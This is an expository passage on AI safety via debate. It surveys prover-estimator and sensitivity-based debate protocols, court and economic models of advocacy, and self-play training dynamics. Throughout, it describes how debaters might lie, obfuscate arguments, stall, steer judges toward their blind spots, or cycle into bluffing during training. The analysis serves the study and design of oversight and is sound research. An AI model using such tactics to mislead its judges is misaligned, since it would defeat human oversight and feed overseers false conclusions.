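*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's task from finding an error to estimating where one is likely to be. Similarly, someone who reviews a large computer program often can't find the bug but can say which parts probably contain one. The protocol first appeared in 2025, and the paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem.

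A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question with yes or no.
2. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then gives "yes" with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance of each combination of true and false.
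5. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a rule fixed in advance turns the results into a yes or no on the original claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 3 to 5 for it.
7. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

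As in the 2018 game, the rewards are zero-sum.

Suppose Bob first gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. If the draw supports the claim, she gains 0.7 times the stake for that round. If not, she loses 0.3 times the stake. When Bob's probabilities for the subclaims also imply 30 percent, her average gain is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. She gains on average only if she can predict the direction in which Bob will contradict himself, or in which a person will contradict him at the end.

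Alice's trick with the hidden factor no longer works. Bob replies that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90 percent chance of being true. This agrees with his earlier view that the number isn't prime, and it doesn't require him to find the false subclaim. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she gains nothing, because she can't find a subclaim for which 90 percent is predictably too high or too low.

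### Stability and provability

These rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can cast a little doubt on each of many subclaims. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims, all of which must hold. Bob can deny the claim completely while being off by only one percentage point on each subclaim. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she can show only that he was slightly wrong.

The first condition, stability, rules out such arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if an error rate of at most ε on each subclaim produces an error rate of at most ρε on the claim. When all 100 subclaims must hold, ρ is 100. The paper contrasts this with a claim that most published studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of them did, the claim becomes false only if a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be wrong. Bob can flip the conclusion only by being wrong by an average of 25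 percentage points on those studies, so ρ is 4.

The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ each round. Bob can keep supporting a false estimate with more false estimates for a while, but when he finally contradicts himself or the human judge, Alice wins back more than she lost.

The other condition is provability, which means an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. She needs only one argument that meets both conditions. For instance, she can't defend a real prime with the ten ranges, because all ten claims have to hold, so she must find a more robust argument.

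Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, when the conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers correctly with probability at least 1 − 5ε at equilibrium. Here ε is a small number that measures how far the set-up falls short of the ideal. The 5 comes from comparing two payoffs. Let d be the number of times the debaters split a claim, and let h = 1/ρ^(d+1). An honest Alice earns at least (1 − 2ε)h on average, whatever Bob does, where the 2ε allows for questions on which a condition fails. If Alice is wrong on a fraction γ of questions, some Bob can hold her to (1 − γ)h + εh. At an approximate equilibrium, the two players together may fall short of their best replies by up to 2εh. A dishonest Alice can therefore persist only if

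(1 − 2ε)h < (1 − γ)h + εh + 2εh,

which simplifies to γ < 5ε. If ε is 0.01, she is wrong on fewer than 5 percent of questions.

"Nearly all questions" means that each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them. The limit is this strict because Alice can lose far more from a single failure than she usually earns. If ρ is 4, d is 3 and ε is 0.01, each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

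The protocol also provides a warning sign if the debaters can't find stable arguments that they know how to defend, because Alice's average payoff then falls below a known threshold. Developers could monitor this payoff during training without knowing the true answers. However, the limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff assumes that Bob replies about as well as he can, so a high payoff could mean that Alice is honest or that Bob is weak.

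### Why it matters which equilibrium the proof uses

The proof also needs a different Bob for each dishonest Alice. It fixes her strategy first, then adjusts his probabilities until she can't distinguish them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then replies to it. They recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice, so that she always faces a good reply.

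The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him can't be used in practice because it repeatedly compares his estimates with the true answers. The bound on the computing power he needs also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. A real Bob might need much less computing power, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

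If Alice cares only about winning, a Stackelberg equilibrium gives her a reason to be honest only when Bob replies well to whatever she does. If Bob is weak, lying may win more often, even if a better opponent would catch her.

Debaters have a much stronger incentive to be honest when honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. This holds even if the opponent is badly trained. Honesty was dominant in the toy game where the judge sided with a lone truth-teller 80 percent of the time. Alice gained by telling the truth whether or not Bob lied, so she didn't need to predict what he would do.

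Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a protocol in which they claim honest argument wins at equilibrium. It covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee applies to each question separately instead of to an average over many questions. Alice gives an answer, breaks it into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the answer is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. After d rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim.

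Suppose 99 papers bear on a question, and Alice's claim is true only if a majority of them support it. She says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing which ones, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26 percent, of finding a misreported paper.

### Testing the dominant-strategy claim

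Honesty is an optimal strategy for Alice under the paper's assumptions. If she can find arguments that stay within the sensitivity limit at every level, and can answer all the subclaims, she wins with certainty by arguing honestly, whatever strategy Bob uses, so no other strategy can do better.

The advantage of honesty can be small, though. Li and colleagues prove only that a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, a liar could win up to 63 debates out of 64. Repeating the debate solves this, since one exposed lie is enough, and 191 runs would catch the liar with 95 percent probability. That is still far less work than checking everything. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the bottom level has 970,299 small claims.

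The claim is only approximately true for Bob. If the rules let him choose which paper to challenge and he knew which one Alice had misreported, he would do better to challenge that one than to pick at random. With enough repetitions, though, picking at random wins almost as often, so he would gain little by switching.

Honesty stops being dominant when the true answer has no robust argument. Suppose that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. The true answer is still "yes", but one error would reverse it, so its sensitivity is 50. If the limit is 4, Alice loses immediately by answering honestly. If she instead says that only 33 papers support the claim, her false answer of "no" has a sensitivity of 66/17, or about 3.9, within the limit. She has misreported 17 of the 66 papers she counts as unsupportive, so Bob's random choice exposes her only 26 percent of the time.

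In one run, lying wins 74 percent of the time and honesty never wins. After 20 runs the liar's chance falls to about 0.3 percent, but honesty's chance is still zero. Li and colleagues regard their limit as natural, since people should distrust a conclusion that one fallible judgement could overturn. But a debater that aims only to win still has a reason to abandon a true but fragile conclusion for a false one that is harder to overturn.

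The proof also treats human judgement as a black box and defines the true answer to each of the smallest questions as the one the judge gives. Strictly speaking, then, the dominant strategy is to give the answer that follows from the judge's verdicts, even where the judge is mistaken, as in the example of the Great Wall of China.

Bob has a much smaller part in this protocol than in the 2018 game, where his desire to win mattered because he had to find the false half. Now he only calculates the sensitivity and picks at random, which an ordinary program could do. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chen, Kalai and Xi that removes the second debater for some calculations, including ones that tolerate errors in a small fraction of their human judgements. For robust arguments, random checks can replace much of the competition in the original proposal.

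Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. Reliably finding a false claim takes a number of human judgements proportional to ρ^d, even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the entire tree of subclaims. In a mathematical proof, where every step must hold, ρ equals the number of subclaims at each level, so the judge must check a large share of the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

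Even a debater that always defends the true answer usually has several winning ways to do so. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true things a debater says, how it frames them or in what order it reveals them.

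## Advocates before an imperfect judge: economic models and courtroom experiments

The complexity proofs assume that people answer only a tiny question at the end of the debate, and that they answer it correctly. In court, a judge or jury has the larger task of listening to two advocates who are paid to win and deciding which one to believe. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have studied when that arrangement leads to the truth.

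### Evidence that advocates can hide but not forge

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) set out the basic economic model in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. The advocates in the model know the facts and can withhold some of them but can't forge evidence.

Suppose a builder has damaged a house and a court must set the compensation. The loss is $0, $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000, and the court initially considers each figure equally likely. The owner and the builder both know that the true figure is $10,000. Either can produce documents proving that the loss is at least or at most a certain amount. The owner wants a high award, and the builder a low one.

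A naive court takes the documents at face value and awards the average of the possible losses they don't rule out. If only the owner presents evidence, she proves that the loss is at least 10 and stops. The remaining possibilities are 10, 20 and 30, so the court awards 20.

A sceptical court asks why the owner did not prove a larger loss. An owner who had lost 30 would have proved it, so this owner must have lost less. An owner who had lost 20 would then have gained by proving a loss of at least 20, so the court concludes that this owner lost 10.

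| Who presents evidence | What the documents prove | Naive court awards | Sceptical court awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only | At least 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Builder only | At most 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 |

A sceptical court therefore needs only one party to find the truth, even a selfish one, provided it knows what that party wants and what evidence they hold. If a flood had destroyed the owner's records without the court knowing, the court would reason the same way and award her nothing.

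The naive court needs both parties. Neither cares whether the court learns the true loss, but each corrects the errors that would hurt them. Milgrom and Roberts show that this works if, for every mistaken decision, at least one party would prefer the decision the court would make with all the evidence, and can supply that evidence. Debate's zero-sum reward meets the first condition, because any mistake that helps Bob hurts Alice by the same amount, but it doesn't ensure that Alice has the evidence. If the builder has lost his documents, the naive court awards 20 again, however much he wants to correct it.

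The model also guarantees only the decision that a fully informed court would make, so a court that misreads an invoice will still get the loss wrong after both sides have shown it everything. Most statements in an AI debate are also easier to fake than an invoice. A debater can invent a statistic as easily as quote a real one, and can get away with it unless the opponent can expose the invention or the judge can check it.

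### Why two partisans may look harder than one neutral investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the advocates already know the facts. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will find them. They consider an organisation that can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or leave things as they are. It should adopt a policy if there is evidence for that policy alone, and change nothing if there is evidence for both or for neither. The organisation can pay investigators according to its final decision, but not directly for the evidence they collect.

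Suppose anyone who looks for evidence for a policy has a 40 percent chance of finding it. A neutral investigator receives a bonus if the organisation changes its policy. If she looks into A alone, she has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. If she also looks into B, her chance of finding evidence for exactly one of them is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent. The second investigation takes as much work as the first but adds only 8 percentage points to her chance of being paid. If she found evidence for both, she would be tempted to hide some of it.

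Suppose the organisation instead hires an advocate for each policy and pays only the one whose policy it adopts. An advocate who doesn't investigate earns nothing, while one who does has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent chance of finding evidence when the opponent finds none. A bonus of the same size therefore gives each advocate three times as much incentive to investigate as it gives the neutral investigator to do her second search.

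This is an argument for rewarding people for winning even when the organisation wants the truth. It depends on the restriction on pay, because an organisation that could reward each piece of evidence directly wouldn't need partisans. Debate has a similar restriction, because developers often can't tell whether a particular objection was sound. A single model that the judge rewards for a convincing answer has little incentive to look for objections to it, while a critic has a strong incentive to find them.

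In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Hyun Song Shin (1998) compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. He concludes that hearing the parties works better, even if the lone arbitrator is as well informed as the parties are on average, because an arbitrator who hears them can place the burden of proof on whichever side should find it easier to produce evidence.

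To see why in a simplified version, suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to be right. When Alice is right, she can prove it 90 percent of the time, but Bob can do so only 30 percent of the time when he is right. If neither offers proof, Bob is probably right, because Alice would usually have proof if she were right. An arbitrator who always sides with Bob in these cases is wrong only when Alice is right and can't prove it, which happens in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent of disputes.

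The arbitrator who investigates alone finds proof 60 percent of the time, whoever is right. In the other 40 percent of disputes she has no clue who is right, so she guesses and is wrong half the time, which gives an overall error rate of 20 percent. The adversarial procedure does better in this example because the parties differ in their chance of having proof. If each had a 60 percent chance, both procedures would err 20 percent of the time. The arbitrator also has to know which party was likely to have proof, just as the sceptical court had to know that the owner still had her records.

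### Experiments with people

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran a series of experiments on court procedure, which they collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975). One, with Allan Lind, tested whether opposing advocates could counteract a judge's bias. Participants judged a case in which a man claimed to have acted in self-defence during a fight. The experimenters first led some participants to expect that such defendants were guilty. All participants then heard the same facts, either from two opposing presenters or from one neutral presenter. The expectation influenced verdicts less when participants heard from opposing presenters.

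In another experiment, law students played lawyers who could pay to uncover more facts about a case. Some represented one side, while others were neutral and worked for the court. When the early facts went against a client, that client's lawyers searched harder than the neutral ones, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model would predict. But when about three quarters of the available facts favoured one side, this extra searching gave the judge a more balanced selection than the facts justified.

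In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker themselves limited the case for adversarial procedure. They recommended letting the parties control the presentation of their cases when a dispute is about how to divide something fairly, but giving that control to a neutral third party when it is about what is true. AI debate is meant for disputes about what is true, where they thought advocates less suitable.

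Michael Block and colleagues (2000) compared the two procedures directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. Participants played the parties and the judge in a dispute where one party wanted to conceal a damaging fact. The parties led the questioning under the adversarial procedure, and the judge led it under the inquisitorial one. The inquisitorial procedure uncovered the fact more often when only the party hiding it knew anything about it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some hint of it.

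Two copies of the same network usually know the same things, so AI debate should resemble the case where the opponent has a clue about what the other side knows. The exception is an obfuscated argument, such as the one about the number with two secret factors.

Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins studied the experts whom opposing sides bring to court. In *Nothing but the Truth?* (2008), participants acting as jurors earned money for correct decisions and heard from experts with opposing financial interests in the jurors' decisions. Game theory predicted that the experts' statements would be useless, but the experts told the truth often enough to improve the decisions. The decisions improved further when experts faced a penalty for lying, when someone might verify their statements, and when the experts could exchange reasons for their answers.

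Their follow-up, *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), examined who benefits. The jurors worked on mathematics problems, and some were much more skilled than others. Hearing two competing experts did not close the gap between them, but adding penalties, verification or an exchange of reasons did. These measures were less effective at making decisions on hard problems as good as decisions on easy ones, which is what debate would need to achieve.

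The 2008 result is encouraging for courts but less so for AI debate. If people told the truth more often than would have maximised their payoffs, part of the benefit may have come from an existing reluctance to lie. Training an AI debater to maximise its reward could remove any such reluctance.

### Luban's objection

The legal philosopher David Luban disputes that a contest between lawyers reliably uncovers the truth. A lawyer who makes an honest witness look like a liar may defend this as part of a system designed to find the truth. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban calls this defense the adversary system excuse. He argues that the excuse is only as good as the system, and he finds little evidence that the system is especially good at finding the truth.

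He objects partly that a wealthy client can afford better lawyers and more investigation, so a case may be better argued only because it is better funded. Even equally skilled lawyers have reason to conceal damaging facts and confuse the jury when this helps them win. If a juror distrusts people with a certain accent, a lawyer can exploit that prejudice against a truthful witness, and the opposing lawyer may be unable to undo the damage.

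One reply, from the legal theorist Lon Fuller, is that judges tend to settle too early on a familiar explanation, and an advocate committed to the other side keeps the question open longer. Thibaut and Walker's experiment on bias gives this some support. Defenders of the system can also argue that unequal funding is a reason to fund the poorer side, and that a judge who investigates alone also has prejudices, and nobody has the job of opposing them.

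Luban accepts part of this. He thinks the adversary system is worth keeping because nobody has shown that the alternatives are better and replacing it would be costly. But he thinks this justification is too weak to excuse lawyers from ordinary moral duties, except in criminal defence, where the purpose is to protect individuals from the state. Similarly, someone could think debate is the best available way to supervise an AI system without putting much trust in the verdicts debate produces.

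AI debate handles the problem of unequal lawyers better, because the same network usually plays both sides. But developers can't make both sides' cases equally easy to argue, and an equally skilled opponent doesn't help much if the judge can't recognise a good correction.

### What courts add to competition

Courts also don't rely on competition alone. Rules of evidence keep out some material that would mislead a jury. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prison. Lawyers may not knowingly present false evidence, and one who deceives a judge may have to appear before that judge again with a damaged reputation. Many lawyers would feel ashamed of winning with a lie.

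Developers can copy some of these safeguards. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an experiment in which debaters supported their arguments with quotations from a text. Verified quotations work like the documents in Milgrom and Roberts's model, since debaters can choose which ones to show but can't make them up. The same paper discusses Irving and colleagues' rule that a judge should automatically vote against any debater caught lying. If lies are easier to refute than truths, an optimal debater should never lie under this rule.

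But prosecutors can charge a witness with perjury years later on new evidence, even if the jury believed the lie. In debate training, the judge who decides the winner usually also decides whether anyone lied, so a lie that convinces the judge goes unpunished. Developers could penalize lies later, but only when someone has managed to check the claim.

Reputation is also hard to reproduce. If the judge sees each debate separately, being caught lying in one doesn't hurt a debater's credibility in the next. Meanwhile, training gives the debater thousands of encounters with the same judge, so it can discover the judge's weaknesses by trial and error, whereas a trial lawyer meets a particular jury once and has to guess at its weaknesses.

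### When the true answer takes too long to defend

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) apply the economists' approach to AI debate. In their simplest model, the world consists of many separate facts. The debaters know them all, and each can reveal N of them. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, but doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal one fact instead of another. The closer a debater's opening answer is to the judge's final belief, relative to the opponent's answer, the greater its reward.

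Debaters in this model can hide facts but never misstate them. Kovařík and Carey justify this by assuming that an opponent would point out any false statement and the judge could test and penalise it. If the question depends on at most N facts, the true answer wins because either debater alone can reveal all of them, but if it depends on even one more, the debate can go completely wrong.

One of their examples is a claim that is true only if many conditions hold. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound. All ten are, but the judge starts out giving each a 50% chance of being sound. Each debater can reveal three facts. Alice, who argues that the bridge is safe, reveals three sound bolts. Bob, who argues that it is unsafe, has no faulty bolts to reveal, so he reveals irrelevant facts about the paint. The judge still knows nothing about the other seven bolts and therefore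 puts the probability that the bridge is safe at (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128.

Two debaters who foresee this will both open with the answer "1 in 128", even though they know the bridge is safe. They have equal ability, never state a false fact and face a judge with no bias about bolts. Alice loses if she says the bridge is certainly safe, only because she doesn't have time to prove it.

A judge as sceptical as the one in Milgrom and Roberts's model would do better. Bob knows about the bolts and wants the judge to think the bridge unsafe, so he would have revealed a faulty bolt if there were one. His choice to talk about paint shows that there isn't. But this reasoning requires a great deal of trust in Bob's ability. Suppose he finds and reveals a faulty bolt 99 percent of the time when one exists. The probability that the bridge is safe, given that he revealed none, is

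(1/128) ÷ (1/128 + 127/128 × 0.01) ≈ 0.44.

Therefore, even if Bob is a very good opponent, the judge will still think the bridge is probably unsafe when he mentions no fault. Bob would have to find faults more than 99.2 percent of the time before the judge could infer from his silence that the bridge is probably safe.

For other questions, scepticism doesn't help. Suppose a light is on if and only if an odd number of ten switches are up. After the debaters have revealed the positions of six switches between them, the judge still sees a 50 percent chance that the light is on, because any unseen switch could reverse the answer. No single switch favours either side, so the judge can't infer anything from a debater's failure to mention one.

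Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling. Bob raises a problem that sounds serious but has an innocent explanation, and Alice has to spend a turn giving it. If each of his objections takes her several turns to answer, the debate ends before she can make her own case.

The model works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each debater then presents its strongest arguments first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The verdict can still be wrong if one side has many small arguments. Suppose the judge starts at 50 percent, and each point for Alice doubles the odds that her claim is true, while each point for Bob halves them. Alice has arguments worth 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 points, and Bob has arguments worth 3, 2 and 1. If each can present only three arguments, both score 6 points and the judge stays at 50 percent.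 With all the evidence, Alice would be 3 points ahead and the odds would be 8 to 1 in her favour, or about 89 percent.

Developers can look for some of these failures by rerunning the debate with the speakers in reverse order. In the model, a large change in the debaters' rewards means the debate is probably far from the truth. One version of the switch example would fail this test badly because the judge, expecting most switches to be down, takes each newly revealed "up" switch to settle the question and sides confidently with whoever spoke last. But passing the test proves little, because the verdict can be wrong even when the order makes no difference, as in the bridge debate.

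### Mistakes that a debater can steer towards

In the bridge example, the judge reasons correctly from the facts it hears. Kovařík and Carey warn that failures like these, which their model produces in unlucky cases, might become normal if the judge starts with a biased picture of the world. Debaters could also manipulate the judge in ways the model leaves out, such as making threats or promising rewards. They wouldn't need to be able to follow through, as long as the judge believed them.

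A debater can exploit only some of a judge's mistakes. If a judge presses the wrong button in a random 10 percent of debates, an honest argument that should always win still wins 90 percent of the time, so lying remains a bad strategy. Buhl and colleagues expect such errors to average out over the course of training. They worry about systematic errors, which favour the same kind of false claim each time. If a trained model predicts the human verdicts, a developer must limit both the human's systematic errors about the world and the model's systematic errors about the human. Buhl and colleagues add that it is hard to know how low these errors must be.

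Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk by a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that even a judge's rare errors matter because debaters can steer an argument towards them. Suppose a judge is right about 99 percent of the small claims that might come up at the end of a debate. If a liar can choose among a thousand ways of arguing for a falsehood, each ending in a different claim, about ten will end in a claim the judge gets wrong. The liar needs only one of these, provided the opponent can't steer the debate away from it.

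The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well they will do against a debater who has learnt their weaknesses. Expertise offers only partial protection. According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), even trained judges let irrelevant starting figures influence them and overestimate how predictable past events were. Letting judges give a probability instead of a verdict helps. As *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* points out, a judge who reports low confidence when a debate becomes confusing is harder to exploit than one who is confidently wrong.

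Voudouris proposes letting a jury decide, an idea that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each juror independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority vote of three jurors is right 65 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 40 percent, a larger jury does worse, and a majority vote of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

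The assumption that jurors err independently is also unrealistic. *Jury theorems*, a survey of this literature, concludes that in almost all real applications huge groups are not infallible, and that theorems suggesting otherwise have misled people about democracy. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much voting helps. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, a panel of K judges reduces the variance of the error to

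(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K

of its value for a single judge. With three independent judges, this is one third. When ρ is 0.8, it is 87 percent, and no number of extra judges can bring it below 80 percent. This is a particular problem for AI juries, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) as a call for solutions. They leave open how jurors should express confidence, whether they should deliberate, and whether people and AI models should serve on the same jury. Carro, Mester and colleagues have begun to test these questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They found that majority voting preserved errors that most of the AI judges shared. They note that their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements, whereas Voudouris and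 colleagues consider it crucial that a jury withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards.

Jurors with varied backgrounds would probably share fewer blind spots, but training against them would still reward a debater for finding the ones they still shared.

### Whether the judge can tell honest play from dishonest play

Perhaps an opponent could correct the judge's mistakes by explaining them. In a blog post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation of its flaw that the judge can understand, and that bad explanations have defeaters too. In the discussion below the post, he imagines an AI system recommending a delivery route to someone who approves any route described as "democratic" without checking its length. This person can be fooled but will see the mistake if someone explains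 it.

Demski worried that a losing debater would keep arguing. Suppose each convincing reply wins one point from the opponent. A debater who has run out of honest replies can try a dishonest one. If the opponent refutes it, the debater loses the point it just gained; otherwise it keeps the point. Trying can't leave the debater worse off, so two such debaters could go on until the verdict depended on who spoke last.

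He therefore proposed taking two points from a debater whose argument is refuted, while still giving the other side one. A debater who replies dishonestly then gains one point if the reply is not refuted and loses one overall if it is. If r is the chance of refutation, the average gain is 1 − 2r, so a debater should concede whenever r is above one half. The game is then no longer zero-sum.

Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, pointed out that the penalty also discourages honest debaters. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob has an honest refutation. If Alice is likely to find a convincing but dishonest reply, Bob is better off conceding, and her lie goes unrefuted. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

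Shah thought that ordinary zero-sum scoring could work if honest arguments eventually reached a point where no convincing reply was possible. If the debate lasted long enough, the honest debater would make the final, unanswered argument, and honesty would be the only equilibrium. But if a clever enough opponent can find a convincing reply to every argument, including the honest ones, honest and dishonest arguments look alike within the game, because each persuades the judge until someone answers it. Shah concluded that in this case no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion could make honesty the only equilibrium.

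Demski accepted this for sufficiently capable debaters, who he suspected could find a reply to anything. He still saw some hope in training, because honest refutations might be much easier to find than dishonest ones. Debaters might then learn to argue honestly before they became capable enough to answer every argument.

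## Whether self-play settles on an equilibrium or keeps cycling

Debaters that learn to be honest early in training could still stop being honest later. In a scenario Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters learn to tell the truth and point out flaws. Once neither lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. In 2018, Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play.

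Equilibrium proofs don't rule out cycling, because they only describe where training would stay if it got there. Unless honesty is a dominant strategy, a debater's best choice can change as its opponent learns, and the two can keep adjusting to each other indefinitely.

### Two learners that never settle

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a very small game. In one version, Alice chooses a number a, Bob chooses a number b, and the payoff is ab. Alice wants the payoff to be high and Bob wants it to be low. The only equilibrium is a = 0 and b = 0.

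Suppose they start at a = 1 and b = 0. Because a is positive, Bob gains by making b negative. Alice then gains by lowering a, and continues until a is negative too. Now Bob gains by raising b, and once b is positive Alice gains by raising a, which brings them back to where they began. If they adjust their numbers smoothly, the point (a, b) travels in a circle around the equilibrium and never gets closer to it.

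Real training moves in steps, which makes matters worse. With steps of size 0.1, the new a is a + 0.1b and the new b is b − 0.1a. Squaring and adding gives

(a + 0.1b)² + (b − 0.1a)² = 1.01(a² + b²).

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 at each step. After 100 steps, or about one and a half turns, the players are 64 percent further from the equilibrium (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64), even though both have followed the direction that helps them most.

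Training can't cycle when a developer trains one model on one fixed score with small enough steps, because each step raises the score and returning to an earlier point would require it to fall. An outward spiral does increase the distance from the equilibrium, but neither player is trained to increase it, and the effect disappears as the steps get smaller. Letcher and colleagues point out that games generally have no single objective, and so no general measure of progress. A network that debates itself gets half the available reward on average whether it is improving, cycling or getting worse.

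The training process still passes the causal test for agency in *Discovering Agents*, because the point would circle the other way if Alice and Bob swapped preferences. But although each player pursues a goal at every moment, the two together don't aim at the equilibrium or at anything else. If the process aimed at the equilibrium, it would correct its course after a disturbance, but if someone pushed the point outwards, it would travel in a larger circle.

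### A cycle between honesty and bluffing

A toy game with invented numbers shows what this could mean for debate. A debater can tell the truth while checking the opponent's claims for lies (guarded honesty), tell the truth and put all its effort into its own case (unguarded honesty), or bluff. Each cell gives the row player's chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

| | Against guarded honesty | Against unguarded honesty | Against bluffing |
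|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarded honesty** | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Unguarded honesty** | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Bluffing** | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

A guarded debater beats a bluffer 90 percent of the time, and a bluffer beats an unguarded debater 80 percent of the time. An unguarded debater beats a guarded one 55 percent of the time, because the guarded debater wastes effort checking an honest opponent for lies.

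At equilibrium, debaters use guarded honesty 40 percent of the time, unguarded honesty 53.3 percent and bluffing 6.7 percent. Against this mix, bluffing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.533 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, and so do the other two strategies, so no debater can gain by changing. The first hope stated in the 2018 paper, that debaters at equilibrium try to tell the truth, is nearly true here. The amount of bluffing depends on the advantage of unguarded honesty over guarded honesty. If that advantage fell from 0.1 to 0.02, bluffing would fall to 1.4 percent.

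Training may never reach that mix. In a standard model of learning, each strategy's share grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its payoff against the current mix. Suppose a network starts with 98 percent unguarded honesty, 1 percent guarded honesty and 1 percent bluffing. Bluffing quickly rises to about 80 percent. Guarded honesty then takes over because it beats bluffing, and unguarded honesty slowly replaces it. A developer who stopped training when bluffing peaked would deploy a checkpoint that bluffs about 80 percent of the time, even though debaters at equilibrium are honest 93 percent of the time.

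If guarded honesty beats unguarded honesty by 0.1 instead of losing by 0.1, it beats both alternatives and is the only equilibrium. In this model of learning, the debaters settle on it even though it isn't a dominant strategy, since bluffing would still earn more against an unguarded opponent. Training therefore settles if a guarded debater wins 55 percent of its debates with an unguarded one, and cycles if it wins 45 percent.

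If they are evenly matched, any honest mix that is at least 43 percent guarded is an equilibrium. These mixes all earn the same reward, so small random changes in training could move the debaters below 43 percent, where bluffing would become advantageous. This drift is the closest match to the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared. Designers can shift these numbers somewhat by telling judges how much to value a good argument compared with a flaw that a debater points out.

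### Averages can settle while play keeps changing

The oldest result on learning in zero-sum games seems more reassuring. In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's whole record of play so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that, in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average behaviour under fictitious play approaches an equilibrium.

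The debaters' current behaviour can still differ from their average behaviour, however. Suppose both debaters in the toy game use fictitious play and begin with unguarded honesty. In round 2 they bluff, which is the best reply to unguarded honesty. They then use guarded honesty for thirteen rounds, until unguarded honesty does equally well against their record, and unguarded honesty for the next eighteen. After 33 rounds their record is 39 percent guarded, 58 percent unguarded and 3 percent bluffing, which is close to the equilibrium. But the best reply to that record is to bluff, so both debaters bluff in round 34.

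Theorists call the first kind of success average convergence. Last-iterate convergence is stronger and requires the players' current strategies to settle on an equilibrium. Developers deploy a single checkpoint, so they need last-iterate convergence unless they can deploy an average.

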